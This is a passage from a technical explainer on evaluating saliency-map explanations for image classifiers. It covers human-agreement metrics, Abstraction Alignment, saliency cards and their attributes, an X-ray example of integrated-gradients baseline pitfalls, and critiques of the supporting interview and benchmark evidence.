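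Calling agreement a "prerequisite" seems too strong. Zhou and colleagues themselves point out that users can come to understand a surprising explanation by correcting their expectations, for instance by learning that punctuation really does affect a model's predictions. Their data also show how an explanation that looks right can mislead. In one film review, the word "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48, as anyone would expect from a model that detects positive opinions. But only 3.1% of more strongly positive words scored at least as high, so a reader who inferred from this example that such words generally do would be wrong.

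So agreement scores could help choose between two saliency methods that have already passed faithfulness tests. Using the scores before those tests risks selecting the method that best hides the model's faults.

### Newer measures of agreement

Recent work has tried to remove some of the causes of misleading scores, starting with the threshold. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, compare the continuous saliency map with the annotation directly. They scale both maps so that their values add up to 1, and then calculate

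$$\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sum_i \left(\frac{a_i + b_i}{2}\right)^2},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two maps' values at pixel $i$. Identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0, as with ordinary IoU. In between, the numbers differ. For the strict saliency set in the 100-pixel example, this formula gives 0.70, while the IoU is 0.36, so nobody should compare scores from the two measures.

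They tested it on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. As the share of training birds on their natural background rose from 50% to 100%, agreement with the bird's outline fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and accuracy on the worst-affected group of birds fell from 81% to 21%. They describe the two declines as almost exactly proportional, but in relative terms agreement fell by 42% and accuracy by 74%. The two did fall together, and this held across 20 trained models at each setting. On 17 facial attributes in CelebA, they found no strong link between agreement and accuracy on the worst-affected group.

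A saliency map shows where the important pixels are but not whether their colour, shape or texture mattered, and this limits every measure in this family. In one of Serianni and colleagues' CelebA results, the maps for "eyeglasses" and "male" overlapped heavily, as if the model used gender to detect glasses. When they trained new models only on photos of people wearing glasses, the map for "male" moved to the mouth. They concluded that the original model had been using different features in the same place for the two labels.

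Chance overlap can also inflate agreement scores, particularly when people and models both favour the middle of the picture. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore reports agreement before and after removing this centre bias. One of its measures rescales the model's map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages the values where people looked, so chance agreement always scores 0.

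In medical imaging, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) measures saliency precision with and without a threshold. Its third measure counts an annotated box as covered if the map highlights any relevant part of it. This is easier to satisfy than GTC and suits a doctor who mainly needs to know that the model didn't ignore a lesion.

### Comparing concepts instead of pixels

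The Shared Interest researchers have since tried an approach that needs no saliency map. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's confusions with a human hierarchy of concepts, in which oak and maple, for example, both belong under "tree". The method adds up the probabilities the model gives to each label through the hierarchy, so that "tree" gets the total for all the species below it. It then measures how much of the model's uncertainty disappears at the higher level.

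Suppose a model splits its probability 60/20/20 between three labels. The entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is about 0.95. If all three labels are trees, the entropy at the next level up is 0, because the model is certain it is looking at a tree. This is an understandable confusion. If the labels belong to three unrelated groups, the entropy stays at 0.95, and the model may have learned something odd, such as grouping elephants with mushrooms because both are grey.

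The researchers applied this to a small CIFAR-100 classifier with 67.7% accuracy. The model was confident in one label or one higher-level group in nearly half of its decisions, but those decisions accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. Half of its mistakes came from images where its predictions spanned at least four unrelated concepts. Some of the other mismatches suggested flaws in the hierarchy. For example, it separates sharks from whales because sharks are fish and whales are mammals, a difference that is hard to see in an image 32 pixels wide.

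Seven experts also tried the method, three on language models that are now old and four on a set of hospital records. The medical experts noticed that the records used vague "unspecified" disease codes far too often. The World Health Organization had already made the codes more specific in the next edition of its disease classification, which suggests that the problem was real. As in the Shared Interest case studies, the method was not compared with another, and the authors acknowledge this.

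Without a saliency map, the method avoids two of the four causes of a misleading score, the saliency method and the threshold. The human reference can still be wrong, and the method works only where somebody has built a suitable hierarchy. It also depends on the model being uncertain, and Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that it reveals little when a model is confidently correct. For example, it would not reveal that a classifier recognised every snowmobile by the rider's helmet if the classifier was always confident.

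## How to choose a saliency method with a saliency card

Saliency cards are based on the idea that every saliency method discards most of what a model computes, and that different methods keep different parts. Boggust and colleagues note that researchers often call their evaluations "tests", "sanity checks" or "axioms", as if an ideal method could pass them all. They think it is more useful to record how a method performs on each evaluation and let users decide which results matter for their task.

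Other benchmarks partly support this. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) tested eight saliency methods on mosaics of four photos, two of which showed the class to be explained. A good map should place its positive scores on those two photos. No method did well on all of their measures, and the rankings changed with the model. On ImageNet mosaics, LIME had the best mean precision (the share of positive scores that fell on the right photos) for one network but the fifth best for another. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people used saliency maps to work out a model's strategy. Plain gradient maps were the worst when the model relied on the background and the best when it relied on fine details of leaves.

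The best method seems to depend on the model and the images. The evidence for the separate claim that it also depends on the user comes from the interviews.

### The ten attributes

To design the cards, Boggust and colleagues reviewed 25 papers on saliency methods and 33 evaluations of them. They identified ten attributes and grouped them into methodology (how a method calculates its scores), sensitivity (how the saliency map responds to changes), and perceptibility (how people read the result).

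| Group | Attribute | What the card records |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology | Determinism | Whether the same input, label and model always give the same map |
| Methodology | Hyperparameter dependence | How much the map depends on settings the user chooses |
| Methodology | Model agnosticism | How much access to the model the method needs |
| Methodology | Computational efficiency | How much computation a map takes |
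| Methodology | Semantic directness | How simple it is to explain what the scores mean |
| Sensitivity | Input sensitivity | Whether the map reflects input changes that alter the output, and ignores those that don't |
| Sensitivity | Label sensitivity | Whether the map changes when the user asks about another label |
| Sensitivity | Model sensitivity | Whether the map changes when the model changes in a meaningful way |
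| Perceptibility | Minimality | How few unnecessary features get high scores |
| Perceptibility | Perceptual correspondence | Whether the pattern people see matches the features' importance, without misleading artefacts |

A card opens with a summary of the algorithm, an example map and references. It then describes the methodology attributes in words, and lists published test results for sensitivity and perceptibility.

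Some of these attributes matter because a method that lacks them could hide a serious fault. One interviewee, a fairness researcher, checks whether a model's decision stays the same when a sensitive attribute such as race is inverted. A method with poor input sensitivity could score race as unimportant even though the decision depends on it. Label sensitivity matters to a computational biologist whose models predict how well one antibody binds to several target molecules. If the saliency map barely changes between targets, it could mislead the biologist about which parts of the antibody matter for each.

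For other attributes, it isn't obvious whether more or less is better. Randomness is usually a nuisance, but one developer of saliency methods wanted it because different maps might reveal several sufficient reasons for the same prediction. Minimality helps with a sequence of hundreds of amino acids, but with a sequence of nine, a user might prefer to see every amino acid that influenced the model.

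Improving one attribute can also make another worse. SmoothGrad makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and averages the resulting maps. This increases minimality by removing visual clutter, but it makes the method non-deterministic and about 20 times slower.

### What a test result means

One example of the evidence on a saliency card is the model-randomisation test by Adebayo and colleagues, which randomises a model's weights to see whether the saliency map changes. The cascading version randomises the layers one after another, starting from the output, until no learned weights remain. The independent version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact.

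If the saliency map for a fully randomised network still traces the dog in a photo, the outline must come from the photo, because the network has learned nothing about dogs. In the summary by Boggust and colleagues, vanilla gradients passes both versions of this randomisation test and guided backpropagation fails both. The card lists these results under model sensitivity, so someone comparing models during training would know to avoid guided backpropagation.

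The computational biologist doubted that these tests measure what they are supposed to. Nobody can be sure that altering a black-box model has changed anything that matters. For example, if a layer is redundant, randomising it may hardly affect the model, so a saliency map that stayed the same would be right, but its method would fail the test.

This is a good objection to the independent version, but it is much weaker against the cascading version, which ends with a network that can no longer classify anything. Testers could also address it by counting only the cases where the model's outputs changed. Boggust and colleagues suggest that model sensitivity may be too broad an attribute and that cards might need to split it up.

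### Choosing a method for X-rays

The radiologist in the interviews had never used a saliency method but hoped to use machine learning in the clinic. They considered three attributes essential: determinism, hyperparameter dependence and perceptual correspondence. A small area of an X-ray can decide a diagnosis, so a map that moved slightly between runs could mislead a doctor, and comparing several maps might take too long. The radiologist also worried that a software vendor might leave an important setting at an unsuitable value.

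Boggust and colleagues compare the methodology of 11 saliency methods. These are the entries for three that a vendor might consider, with times for one ImageNet photo on one graphics processor:

| | LIME | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same map every time? | No | Yes | Yes, unless the baseline is random |
| Settings | The simple model, and how to alter the input | Which convolutional layer, and how to enlarge the map | The baseline, and how to approximate the integral |
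| Access needed | Inputs and outputs only | Gradients and a convolutional layer | Gradients |
| Time per map | About 10 seconds | About 0.01 seconds | About 0.1 seconds |

LIME is not deterministic. A vendor could fix the random seed so that LIME always returned the same map, but this would only hide that a different seed gives a different map.

Integrated gradients is deterministic with a fixed baseline, but its usual baseline is dangerous here. The score for pixel $i$ is

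$$(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)\,d\alpha,$$

where $x$ is the image, $b$ is the baseline and $f$ is the model's output. With an all-black baseline, $b_i = 0$. If the pixel is black too, the first factor is 0, and so is the score, however strongly the model responds to that pixel. Black pixels in an X-ray can indicate a fracture.

Suppose a model takes the brightness $x$ of a single pixel of bone, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and outputs $1 - x$ as its fracture score. A dark crack has $x = 0$, so the output is 1. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives the pixel a score of 0. With a white baseline, it gives $(0 - 1) \times (-1) = 1$, the entire output. Both scores are calculated correctly. Integrated gradients explains the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on the baseline, and this model already gives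 an all-black image the highest possible fracture score.

A white baseline would just move the problem to white pixels, which also mean something in an X-ray. Averaging maps from several baselines might help, but somebody would have to test that.

A baseline of zeros isn't always black. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses a zero baseline on images with normalised pixel values. Normalising usually subtracts the dataset's average, so 0 becomes a mid-range shade, and pixels of that shade get a score of 0. A useful card therefore needs to state the baseline's actual colour.

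That leaves Grad-CAM, if the model is a convolutional network. It is deterministic, and neither of its settings is as obviously easy to get wrong. But its map is coarse. In ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, the last convolutional layer divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 7-by-7 grid. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and a hairline fracture could be much narrower than that. None of the saliency card's ten attributes directly covers resolution.

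Grad-CAM also does badly on the radiologist's remaining priority, perceptual correspondence, with two fails and one inconclusive result in the summary of published tests. Some of these tests compare the map with human annotations, so a low result could also come from a flaw in the model, as the previous section explained. Even so, a vendor who read the cards would learn that two common choices are unsuitable with their default settings and the third needs more testing before anyone relies on it in a clinic.

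### What the interviews showed

The nine interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes each. MIT News' *New tool helps people choose the right method for evaluating AI models* reports eight participants, possibly because only eight had used saliency methods before. Those eight discussed all ten attributes, ranked them for their own work and then looked at example cards. The radiologist, the ninth participant, discussed only five, illustrated with X-rays.

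This table shows how many participants called each attribute essential or unimportant. The last column shows how many of the 33 published evaluations test each attribute.

| Attribute | Essential | Unimportant | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | 3 | 1 | – |
| Hyperparameter dependence | 3 | 0 | – |
| Model agnosticism | 3 | 2 | – |
| Computational efficiency | 2 | 5 | – |
| Semantic directness | 2 | 4 | – |
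| Input sensitivity | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Label sensitivity | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Model sensitivity | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Minimality | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Perceptual correspondence | 3 | 3 | 5 |

For eight of the ten attributes, at least one person considered the attribute essential and another considered it unimportant. Two people considered minimality essential, and four considered it unimportant. The computational biologist needed minimal maps because colleagues would otherwise have to study hundreds of amino acids. A developer of saliency methods preferred less minimal maps, for fear that a minimal one would leave out a spurious correlation. The radiologist didn't expect minimal maps because noise is familiar in medical images, although researchers often assume that clinicians want a sharp map.

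Nine people are enough to show that priorities can conflict, since that takes only one real disagreement, but far too few to show how common each priority is. The interviewers also introduced the attributes before asking about them, so some participants may have said an attribute was important even though they would never have raised it themselves.

The interviews provide weaker evidence that the cards work. According to the paper, participants used the cards to pick a well-suited method "in just a few minutes". But nobody checked whether these methods suited their tasks better than the popular ones they had used before. There was also no comparison group that spent the same amount of time reading the original papers or a plain list of advice. And people tend to be polite about a tool after a helpful conversation with its designers.

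A better test would give people a model with a planted fault, such as a network that relies on a dark mark to detect fractures. Half would choose a saliency method with the cards and half without, and the researchers would count how many in each group found the fault. The black-baseline problem would suit this test well because the card has a specific warning about it, which should change which method people choose.

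In the interviews, the clearest benefit of saliency cards was that they gave people more precise vocabulary. One developer first expected every method to be faithful. After discussing the attributes, the developer specified that methods should be sensitive to the label and the model, and that input sensitivity didn't matter for their work. A user told only that a method was "faithful" might have wrongly assumed that it was sensitive to the input too.

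### Gaps and doubtful entries

A saliency card can only include results from tests that somebody has run. Boggust and colleagues single out perceptual correspondence as under-researched compared with input and model sensitivity. But label sensitivity has the fewest tests, covered by only two of the 33 evaluations they list, even though five participants called it essential and none called it unimportant.

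Testing is also uneven across methods. Researchers have tested integrated gradients much more thoroughly than SIS, and participants found it hard to compare methods evaluated with different tests.

The summary marks each result as a pass, a fail or inconclusive, and Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that these labels can be subjective. If one method beats another in an evaluation, both might pass, neither might, or only the winner might. When an evaluation includes random baselines or other controls, they use those to decide. They say that cards must also describe the results in words, though a reader in a hurry will probably still look at the pass and fail marks.

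A table in the saliency cards paper conflicts with one of the paper's main findings, repeated by MIT News, that no surveyed method was both model agnostic and computationally efficient. The table lists RISE as having no requirements on the model and taking on the order of 0.1 seconds per map. RISE covers parts of the image with random masks and weights each mask by the model's confidence in what remains visible. If the timing is right, RISE works on any model and is about as fast as integrated gradients. It would then take about 28 hours to produce maps for a million photos on one processor, compared with nearly four months for LIME.

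The timing for RISE may well be wrong. RISE has to run the model on many masked copies of each image, but LIME, which works similarly, takes about 100 times as long in the same table. Fresz and colleagues also found LIME and SHAP slower than gradient-based methods, though they didn't time RISE. The timing code is public, so anyone could rerun it. Until someone does, it is safer to say that model-agnostic methods are usually slow than that no fast one exists.

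### Upkeep and use

Boggust told MIT News that she hoped the cards would be "living documents" that grow with the field. The MIT Visualization Group's *Saliency Cards* repository on GitHub holds a template and cards for existing methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. Anyone can propose a new card, add test results or suggest a change to the attributes.

By early 2026 the repository had 154 commits, or saved changes, but that number shows little about outside help because it includes the group's own edits. The front page still said that XRAI had no input-sensitivity tests and suggested running them as an easy way to contribute. Evaluating someone else's method is a lot of work, though, and adds only one line to a card. Either nobody had taken up the suggestion or nobody had updated the page, and both would be a problem for documents that depend on volunteers.

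Other researchers have taken more interest in the idea of saliency cards than in the cards themselves. Fresz and colleagues cite them as a documentation format, but call them "more anecdotal and use-case specific" than explainability fact sheets, an earlier format. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes an "explainability card" that similarly separates a description of the method from measurements of its performance.

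*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes saliency cards as closely related to its own proposal, explanation cards, which document individual explanations instead of methods. In one example, a system refuses someone a loan and advises them to save 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that this advice holds only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that a change of job could alter the decision.

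This is useful because a hospital can learn about the general problem with black baselines from a saliency card, but a doctor can't use the card to judge whether the map for a particular patient's X-ray is reliable. Günther and colleagues also require the provider to state what a user can conclude, while saliency cards still leave users to work out which attributes they need. The drawback is that the provider has to derive guarantees for each explanation. Günther and colleagues do this for tables of personal data such as age and income, but it would presumably be much harder for the thousands of pixels in an image.

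### Choosing by the question

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) start from the question the user wants to answer. "Why husky?" is about one label, while "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" contrasts two. "Why dog?" is about a group of labels, and "Why car and not truck?" contrasts two groups. A patch of fur might distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu without explaining why the model classified the image as a dog.

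Label sensitivity, the closest attribute on a saliency card, only partly covers whether a method can show why a model predicted one label rather than another. It records whether the method's maps for "husky" and "shih-tzu" differ, but different maps don't necessarily show the reason for the prediction. A card could easily include an entry for the questions users can answer with the method.

Elisha and colleagues propose a measure for each of four kinds of question. All four work by blacking out the highest-scoring 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and tracking the model's probabilities. For "Why car?", a map is good if blacking out these pixels sharply lowers the probabilities of all the car labels. For "Why car and not truck?", the probabilities of the truck labels should also rise.

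They tested ten combinations of saliency method and model type, adapting the methods to each question where necessary. These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where higher is better:

| Method | One label against another | One label against its group | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated integrated attributions | 25.07 | 5.38 | 46.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.64 | 4.52 | 42.58 |
| Score-CAM | 22.10 | 4.40 | 41.66 |
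| SHAP | 15.91 | 3.32 | 33.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.48 | 2.68 | 27.64 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, and that order hardly changes across the other reported models and datasets. So the question determines which map to compute, but in these tests it made almost no difference to which method came out best. This weakens the case for choosing a method by the question, and it is also some evidence against the premise that no single method suits everyone.

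One reason to be careful with that conclusion is that three of the four researchers helped develop the winning method, iterated integrated attributions, which extends integrated gradients to several layers of the network. The four measures also all black out pixels and track probabilities, so similar rankings aren't very surprising. They don't measure determinism, settings or speed, which is where many of the interviewees' priorities differed.

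Blacking out pixels would also be a problem for the radiologist, because covering a black fracture with black changes nothing. A map that correctly highlighted the fracture would get no credit for it. Elisha and colleagues found similar trends when they used blur or noise instead, but they tested everyday photos, where the important features are seldom black.
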